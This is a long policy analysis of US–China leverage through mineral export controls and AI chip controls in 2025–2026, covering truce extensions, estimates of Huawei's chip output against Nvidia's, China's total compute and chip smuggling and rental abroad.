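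In Washington on 24 September, Trump and Xi extended the truce, which was due to expire in November, by only two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that China was on course to buy the promised 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on \$17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also said that rare earth deliveries were falling short. China's government welcomed the extension, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but they left the chip controls unresolved.

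In November the United States issued a new rule against smuggling and the use of chips abroad. MOFCOM said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour but did not settle the dispute. One consultant told Ng that progress on farm trade was easier and might build trust. That month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who strongly favours chip sales to China, resigned and then returned to the post after Trump lobbied for him.

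China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire on 27 November, but MOFCOM extended the suspension three days before that date. A researcher at the ministry told reporters that China was being patient but had "many options", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Xi also has a reason to avoid a crisis before the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027.

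### The position in early December 2026

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| China's April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths | in force |
| China's October 2025 controls | paused until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | in force |
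| US Affiliates Rule | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US licence requirements for AI chips, HBM and chipmaking equipment | in force, with case-by-case review for H200-class chips |

While the gallium ban is suspended, Chinese exporters still need licences under the 2023 rule, and MOFCOM can delay or refuse them. China's two suspensions expire 17 days apart, so it could let the October controls take effect on 10 January and still have the gallium ban to bargain with.

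### Camba's five tests

Camba asks which country's leverage would have lasted longer if both had used it to the limit in 2025. He compares them on durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability, and concludes that the United States has the advantage on all five.

**Durability** is how long the pressure lasts. Camba thinks a mineral ban does most of its damage at the start, because high prices and alarmed governments lead to new mines and refineries. Chip controls, in his view, keep working because they stop Chinese companies from learning by using and copying the best technology. His main example of adaptation is Japan after 2010. Fifteen years of diversification helped Japan with some rare earths, but it still lost most of its dysprosium and yttrium imports between 2024 and 2026.

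**Replaceability** is how easily a buyer can find another source. Western companies invented much of the separation technology, and the United States, Australia and Brazil have large deposits. Camba accepts that dysprosium, terbium and scandium would take longer to replace than the more common rare earths. For chipmaking equipment, he puts the American and allied share at about 90%. His argument is strong here, because building a new rare earth refinery is difficult, but building a Chinese replacement for an EUV machine is much harder.

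His argument about precision is weaker. American rules can single out chips above a certain speed, whereas he expects a Chinese mineral ban to hurt Chinese manufacturers by raising prices at home. He cites a 40% rise in the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025. But China's April rule did not cover that oxide, and an export restriction would normally leave more of a material inside the country. Yttrium oxide, for example, has stayed cheap in China while its price in Europe has soared. MOFCOM can also choose its targets by approving some buyers and refusing others, as its treatment of Japan shows.

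Camba uses **feedback** to mean the effect of using leverage now on how much of it remains later. China's controls have increased support in both American parties for mines and refineries. Chip sales to China, by contrast, bring in money that American designers can spend on the next generation of chips, but the benefit he describes under durability comes from withholding chips. Selling older chips while withholding the newest gets some of both benefits, but it also gives China more compute. Chip controls also encourage substitution. Fishman argues that each use of an economic weapon gives other countries a reason to depend less on the United States.

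**Sustainability** concerns the burdens at home. Refining rare earths has polluted China's land and water, and China faces rising labour and clean-up costs, while American chip companies can draw on deep capital markets. Camba gives much less weight to whether a government will accept the political consequences of keeping a control. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks after issuing it, although its chip companies were not short of capital.

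Camba acknowledges that China's threats won that suspension. He forecasts the outcome of a contest in which both countries use all their leverage, which neither has done. His account of what might happen by the 2030s is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't fit the events of 2025, when the supposedly stronger side made several of the concessions.

### Why the United States gave ground

The Straits Times credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Fishman, a former US sanctions official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, explains why the controls could have this effect. One of his requirements for a chokepoint is that it lets a country do far more harm than it suffers. China earned about \$3.4 billion from rare earths and magnets in 2024, while Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that American GDP would fall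 by 2.2%, or more than \$600 billion, if the United States lost 30% of its neodymium supply.

The estimated fall of 2.2% may be too high, because it assumes that manufacturers find few ways to economise. A fall that size would be about half as deep as the American recession of 2007 to 2009, and the production that car factories lost in 2025 caused nothing on that scale. But even if the estimate is twenty times too high, the damage would be about \$30 billion, nearly nine times China's revenue from these exports.

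The economist Robin Brooks, quoted by Ma, thought instead that American tariffs were hurting Chinese exporters so badly that China had to escalate in October. Their profits may well have been falling, but Fishman reports that China's total exports set an annual record in 2025 because companies sold more to other countries. That makes desperation a less likely motive.

Timing may account for much of the disagreement about leverage. Suppose a mineral cutoff would cost the United States 10 units a month, while chip controls cost China 1 unit in the first month, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on, as its computers fall further behind. After $t$ months the total costs are

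$$\text{United States: } 10t \qquad \text{China: } \frac{t(t+1)}{2}$$

In this invented example, the United States has lost 60 units and China 21 after six months. The totals are equal after 19 months, and after three years China has lost 666 and the United States 360. The example shows how Camba could be right about the long run and American negotiators could still concede in the first few months. Factories were already short of magnets in 2025, while the main harm to China from the chip controls was that it might be unable to train some models later.

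Mineral pressure has had limits, though. In summer and autumn 2025 it helped China reverse three recent measures: the software restriction, the H20 licence requirement and the Affiliates Rule. But the December 2024 ban did not end the HBM controls, and China never obtained EUV machines or Nvidia's newest chips this way. The United States also issued another chip rule in November 2026, two months before the truce was due to expire, which suggests that mineral leverage is weaker than some accounts claim. The H200 decision did relax an older control, but it is hard to attribute to minerals because Trump wanted to protect the truce, Nvidia had lobbied for the sales, and the government stood to collect a quarter of the money.

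### Answering with supply

IFP argued in October 2025 that the United States should not trade chip controls for minerals. In its view, China had tightened its rare earth controls partly because the United States had imposed and then revoked the software restriction, which suggested to China that more pressure would bring more concessions. IFP proposed that negotiators offer lower tariffs but not looser security controls. It also proposed that the government support several competing rare earth companies with loans, purchase guarantees and insurance against falling prices, and that a new reserve buy when prices collapsed and sell when they spiked.

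This account fits the sequence from May to October 2025 well. It does not explain why China restricted gallium and germanium in 2023 or banned them in 2024, when the Biden administration was not offering to trade its chip controls for anything. Refusing to negotiate might remove one motive for retaliation, but China would still have others. The H200 concession also did not lead to new mineral controls against the United States. China extended the truce twice in November 2026, even after the new chip rule.

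Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers new supply to concessions. "Supply is elastic," he wrote, meaning that producers respond to high prices, often faster than officials expect. He did not expect China's leverage to last long. Because China can also drive prices down, he supports price floors like the one in the US government's deal with MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass. The government guarantees the company \$110 a kilogram. If the market price is \$70, the government pays the remaining \$40, and if the price rises above \$110, it shares the gain. Such a guarantee would have protected Molycorp from the price collapse that ruined it. IFP objects that the government chose one company without a competition and tied the payments to a price index from China.

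Ball cites the 2020 face mask shortage, which manufacturers ended within months, as an example of elastic supply. Fishman counters that China's large share of the mask market was never a chokepoint because masks are simple and cheap to make, whereas a typical rare earth mine takes nine years to start producing. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said the United States could break China's hold in two years. The evidence so far lies between these estimates. Lynas, which already had a mine and a refinery, plans to produce yttrium in 2028, about three years after China restricted it. Ball's view is least convincing on the heavy rare earths, whose prices outside China were still rising 19 months after the April 2025 controls.

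Ball suspected that China would vary its enforcement to weaken the response from new producers. Price floors protect the companies that have them from such tactics, but they provide no metal while new plants are being built. Until those plants open, a government that rules out concessions has to rely on stockpiles and substitutes.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both hawks who want tighter chip controls and negotiators who want to trade them. It argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because smugglers get around the rules and developers find ways to do more with less computing. It also faults the United States for changing direction too often. Trump scrapped Biden's worldwide rule on chip exports and relaxed the controls on the H200, while members of Congress tried to tighten them. Allies such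 as the Netherlands and Japan cannot plan around a policy that changes so quickly. The paper recommends adding internationally agreed limits on who can use advanced models and on renting computers through the cloud.

China's reluctance to buy the H20 and H200 supports part of this criticism, because a concession is worth little in a negotiation if the other government tells its companies to refuse it. But if chips mattered as little as Chatham House suggests, He Lifeng would have had less reason to ask in Madrid for the removal of all export controls, and MOFCOM would have had less reason to protest in November 2026. China may want access to the best chips and chipmaking machines but not want its companies to depend on older chips that the United States could cut off again.

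American policy has also mixed two aims that Fishman separates, weakening a rival and coercing it. Controls meant to weaken a rival work only while they stay in place, whereas controls meant to coerce it give the government something to withdraw in return for a change in behaviour. Licensing the H20 was therefore a setback for officials who wanted to hold back Chinese AI, even if the United States got its magnets. The same decision helped officials who wanted China to stay dependent on American chips, until China told its companies not to buy the H20.

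## How much computing power China makes and buys

McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Trump administration approved H200 sales to China partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. If Huawei could soon supply Chinese buyers, refusing licences would cost Nvidia money without denying China much compute. Outsiders find it hard to judge whether Huawei could do so because the company does not publish its chip output. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put China's output at 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans put the company's at 300,000 to 400,000. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated 805,000.

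### From chips to compute

For companies that publish accounts, analysts can divide sales by a typical price. For Huawei, they work from the supplies its chips need. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, contains two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so

$$\text{910Cs made} \approx \text{packaging yield} \times \min\left(\frac{\text{good logic dies}}{2},\ \frac{\text{memory stacks}}{8}\right)$$

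Confusing dies with chips makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two, and counting only the dies may leave a shortage of memory unnoticed.

Even a correct chip count can be a misleading measure of computing power, because some chips are much less powerful than others. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips and 116,000 of its H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The H20s outnumbered the H800s by nearly 13 to 1 but had less than twice the total compute (224,000 H100e compared with 116,000).

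### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Epoch estimates how much of each kind of memory Huawei can get and assigns it to the chips that can use it. The last column below is the number of chips times their rated speed in H100 equivalents (H100e), which is 0.76 for the 910C and about 0.51 for both versions of the newer Ascend 950.

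| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, with 23 million H100e between them:

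$$\frac{0.88}{23} \approx 3.8\%$$

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and Nvidia's average chip is nearly seven times as fast. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Huawei, its chips provide only 6% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped more than twice as much computing power in Google's TPUs as Huawei will make all year.

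McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had reached a similar result in December 2025 by combining Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans with guesses about production. He estimated that Huawei would produce under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 if it made a million chips, and 4% if it made two million.

Huawei does better on memory speed. The 950DT moves data to and from memory about as fast as an H100. If it costs \$20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Software is a disadvantage for Huawei. McGuire reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in practice, below its rated 76%.

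### SMIC, CXMT and the foreign parts

SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies in China, cannot buy EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors in a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030. Epoch AI also attributes the faster speed of Nvidia's chips to larger dies, better circuit design, higher clock speeds and more power.

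SMIC can nevertheless make many dies. Patel and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected its capacity for advanced chips to rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer fits about 80 dies the size of the 910C's. At a yield of 40%, 60,000 wafers a month would give 23 million good dies a year, enough for more than 11 million chips at two per chip. SMIC also makes phone chips, but Huawei would need only a fraction of this capacity to exceed its actual output.

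Memory is the tighter limit, and until 2026 Huawei relied on stocks of foreign components. Despite the export controls, it obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC. Chinese companies also bought 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung delivered seven million of those in the month between the announcement of the American HBM controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Those seven million were enough for 875,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, more than all the AI chips it made in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of the stock in 2026.

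CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Patel and colleagues forecast that it would make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei's total output would therefore fall. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM is close to theirs, but its estimate for Huawei's total is about five times as high. Leftover and smuggled memory accounts for part of the difference, but most of it comes from the 950PR, which Huawei apparently designed around the slower memory that CXMT already made in quantity. Huawei intends this chip for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt, because it needs a lot of calculation but less memory speed than writing the answer. Patel and colleagues were right that HBM was the bottleneck, but they underestimated how far Huawei could work around it because they had dismissed slower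 memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

### The forecast to 2030

To see what Huawei could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch AI also calculated its output from Chinese HBM alone. On that basis Nvidia makes about 200 times as much compute in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028:

$$\text{2026: } 73 \times 2.7 \approx 200 \qquad \text{2028: } 11 \times 9 \approx 100$$

The first number in each product is Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM, and the second is its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory. The memory advantage shrinks because CXMT is expanding. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. By 2028, Huawei's weaker chips therefore hold it back almost as much as the shortage of memory, and extra HBM does less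 to close the gap. Huawei would make about a million H100e that year from Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China has 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. To get there from 880,000, Huawei would have to roughly double its output every year, while worldwide sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

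Huawei plans to improve its chips by stacking two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack logic on a much denser process. In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster timetable for its next chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, noted this timetable but still thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030. The 950PR was a surprise, which is a reason to treat such forecasts with some caution, but Huawei would need several surprises of that size to change the conclusion.

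### Licensed chips that did not arrive

ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2025 Chinese companies had legally bought foreign chips with the computing power of about 460,000 H100s. H20s made up nearly half of that computing power. H20 sales stopped when the United States required a licence for them in April 2025. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that July. Chinese officials discouraged purchases after Washington eased the restriction.

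The H200 sold little better in China. Nvidia first shipped it there in the quarter to 26 July 2026, six months after BIS relaxed its licensing policy. These sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's \$89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). In the next quarter Nvidia sold China \$2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of \$107.6 billion. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips, but did not explain why.

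At an assumed \$30,000 a chip, the two quarters' sales come to at most 110,000 H200s. McGuire had calculated what would happen if China received three million in 2026.

By then the Chinese government was holding up the Nvidia H200 chips. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so American licences were no longer the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the power to run them.

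The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At \$30,000 each, the chips would be worth \$18 billion, more than five times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in the two quarters. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales to China, or the sources overstated the number. If the sources were right, the chips in storage had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

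McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. But China also restricted the H200, a much better chip, so it now seems more likely that China wants to depend less on American suppliers, though officials may also be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

### China's total stock

ChinaTalk made the most detailed public count of all the compute that Chinese companies can use. It includes chips up to roughly the end of 2025.

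| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About 1.8 million H100e of this is in China. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and several smaller designers made the rest. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burned out. The low and high ends of its range for the total are close to the sums of the four low estimates and the four high ones. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller.

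A second ChinaTalk author started instead from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Both methods are so uncertain that the close match is partly luck. A reader's comment on the article cites an official figure from a Chinese government speech, which put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The official figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, which is not far from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

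ChinaTalk compares its total for China with a world stock of 20 million H100e, which gives China about 14%. That share has probably fallen since. Huawei's 2026 production would raise China's total to about 3.7 million, but Nvidia alone will have added 23 million to the world total. The number of smuggled and rented chips would have to grow very quickly to make up the difference.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

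Satellite images provide a check that does not rely on sales figures alone. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on and around each building and estimated how much heat these could remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. They worked out which chips probably filled the racks from Huawei's sales at the time. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers indicated which buildings were running.

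Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older Ascend chips in operation, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (81,000 H100e), with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Only two other Chinese sites that they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

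A single site with the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would have more than seven times Horinger's compute and about half of Colossus 2's. Beijing's import limits therefore affect the size of China's largest data centres as well as the country's total compute.

### Evidence that Huawei is doing better

Some reports make Huawei and other Chinese designers look stronger. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular AI models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese AI chips. Iluvatar, a smaller designer, says its newest chip beats the H200 on some measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026).

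Popular models run on Chinese chips, which is good evidence that the chips work in commercial service but little evidence of how many Huawei can make. According to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek plans a cluster of about a gigawatt using the 950DT. Epoch AI expects the next building at Horinger to draw about 135 megawatts for some 76,000 of these chips. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about 560,000, but Huawei can make only about 320,000 in 2026. The finished cluster would have the computing power of about 280,000 H100s, a quarter of what Colossus 2 has now.

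A decision by Huawei also points to a shortage. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China.

### China's compute without the controls

Patel and colleagues estimated that without the memory shortage, Huawei would build more than five million 910Cs in 2026. This assumes it could get HBM for every advanced logic die that China could make. Those 910Cs would equal about 3.8 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output.

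Lifting the HBM controls would probably achieve less than this. Five million 910Cs need 640 million gigabytes of HBM, more than a third of what Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would use at 288 gigabytes each. Memory makers don't have that much to spare, so Huawei would have to outbid Nvidia. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that SMIC still has no EUV machines and that Huawei cannot order from TSMC, which made its AI chips until American rules stopped it in 2020. With access to TSMC, Huawei could design much faster chips.

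Most Chinese companies would rather buy from Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expect developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Free trade would therefore mainly affect imports.

Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. The same share of its 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e. That may overestimate what China would buy without the controls, because American cloud companies have since raised their spending and now invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. If Nvidia's output were split between the two groups in proportion to that spending, the Chinese companies would get an eighth of it, or 2.9 million H100e. McGuire thinks they spend so little mainly because they cannot get the chips, in which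 case an eighth is too low.

Excluding smuggled and rented chips, Huawei's output and the H200s that Nvidia sold to China come to about one million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026. This is between a sixth and a third of what China might get under free trade. Beijing is responsible for part of the shortfall, since releasing the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would raise the total to 1.6 million. Much of the gap with the United States would exist even without export controls, because American companies would still spend more and buy several times as many chips.

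### Whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers and government support they would not otherwise have had. Geopolitechs reports that in August 2025 a Huawei executive claimed Chinese companies had largely overcome the American restrictions.

The case that export controls spur China's chip industry is strongest for investment. Huawei spent \$7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will use six times as many wafers for HBM at the end of 2026 as a year earlier. Epoch AI thinks the controls could also improve Huawei's software, because developers who have to use its Ascend chips find faults in the software and help fix them.

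Huawei made about 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and should make 1.5 million in 2026. But the newer chips are slower than the 910C, so the total computing power of its output should grow only about 1.6-fold in 2026, from roughly 550,000 H100e to 880,000. The world market is growing faster. Much of Huawei's earlier growth depended on dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung, so it is weak evidence of what China's own factories can do. Chips with Chinese memory should account for about 500,000 H100e of the 2026 total.

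China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the controls, and set up its first national chip fund in 2014. Since 2025 it has limited imports of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to license, which protects Huawei from competition just as American controls do. The controls probably brought forward Chinese investment in chipmaking, but they also denied SMIC the machines and Huawei the memory that would have let them produce more.

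In 2026, Huawei already had more orders than it could fill and lacked the memory to make more chips, so selling H200s to China could not have slowed it by taking away customers, as some officials hoped it would. Competition from Nvidia would matter more once CXMT can supply enough HBM for Huawei to make more chips than it can sell.

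## Smuggling and rented computing abroad

Chinese companies also use many American chips that appear in neither Huawei's output nor Nvidia's licensed sales. Only some of this is illegal, though press reports often call all of it evasion. Smugglers break American law when they move controlled chips to China without a licence. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a Malaysian data centre without breaking any American rule. Nvidia also broke no rule when it designed the H800 and the H20 to stay within the limits and sold them openly in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts Chinese purchases of the H20 at almost \$18 billion.

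BIS can stop sales of a chip like the H20 by changing its export requirements. Smuggling is already illegal, so reducing it takes investigators. Restricting the rental of computing abroad required a new rule from BIS, because no existing rule covered it.

### How much computing power smugglers have delivered

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median equals about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smugglers would have supplied most of the AI compute in China.

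Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it listed cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone to China or disappeared. It left out attempts known to have failed. The cases came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scaled it up to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

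$$\text{total smuggled} \approx \frac{\text{compute in known cases that reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling that comes to light}}$$

Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled computing power that reached China is 530,000 H100e. Its median for the share that comes to light is 25%, which implies that known cases account for about 130,000 H100e. If that figure is right, the total would be about 160,000 H100e at a share of 80% and 1.3 million at 10%, and Epoch AI considers this whole range of shares plausible. Its interval for the total is 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so uncertainty about the share explains most of the interval's width.

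Nobody can measure the share directly. Epoch AI based its guess partly on estimates that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It expects investigators to find a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. Large operations may be easier to notice than small ones. If so, the known cases already cover much of the volume, and the true total is towards the low end. But investigators can know about a case long before the public does.

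The second estimate starts from the market for smuggled chips inside China. Selling them is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can talk to them. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. Multiplying the low ends of both ranges gives about 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Such extremes are unlikely, but the final interval is still wide, from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100e for the two years, with a median of about 700,000.

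The two methods rely on different guesses, so it is reassuring that their medians are fairly close. But their evidence partly overlaps. Five cases appear in both lists, and some of the chips that reporters saw on sale in 2025 may have come from the largest case in the first list. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, which narrowed the interval. If the two estimates share some errors, the interval understates the real uncertainty.

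Earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table gives the estimates in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
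| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

About half of the difference for the two years comes from the number of chips, which Epoch AI puts at 466,000 and ChinaTalk at 378,000. The rest comes from the kind of chip. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s. In support of this, the Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell model, was both the most wanted chip on the Chinese market and the easiest to find. The three estimates broadly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

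All the estimates show that smuggling grew rapidly in 2025. The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 contributed by cutting off the best legal alternative. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than \$1 billion worth of AI chips in roughly the three months before Washington relented. Epoch AI does not forecast smuggling for 2026. Licensed H200s could reduce the demand for smuggled chips, but few have reached Chinese buyers. American investigators have also broken up several large smuggling operations.

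### The main cases

Two cases account for about 90% of the compute on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The larger involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department indicted several of its employees, accusing them of diverting \$2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifies only \$510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but because prosecutors also say that most of the servers went there, Epoch AI assumes that at least half did.

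The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. This evidence is much weaker than an indictment, because the gap between chips imported and chips found does not show where the missing ones went. Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none went to China.

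American officials moved slowly against Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the government's account. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore police. The Justice Department later took over. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List only in November 2026. By then Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and he was reinstated on the day of the listing. Bonifacic's *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (2026) reports that Nvidia also set up a committee to oversee its export compliance.

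As of 1 December 2026, prosecutors had filed no public charges against Megaspeed, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through the country to Malaysia.

The other ten cases on Epoch AI's list add up to about 28,000 H100e. The largest involves about 10,000 H100s, and the smallest involves six older chips. In one of the few cases with a plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. If the Supermicro case had stayed secret, the known total would be half as large, so one more indictment could change these estimates considerably.

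### Renting chips abroad

A company can train a model on chips in a distant data centre by sending the data and program over a network and receiving the finished model the same way. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that some military systems need chips on site, but that rented chips are more than sufficient for training frontier models and for most commercial work.

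Tan gives several examples. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train models for finance and science. Tencent signed a \$1.2 billion contract with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their newest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers often reserve capacity there for five to seven years.

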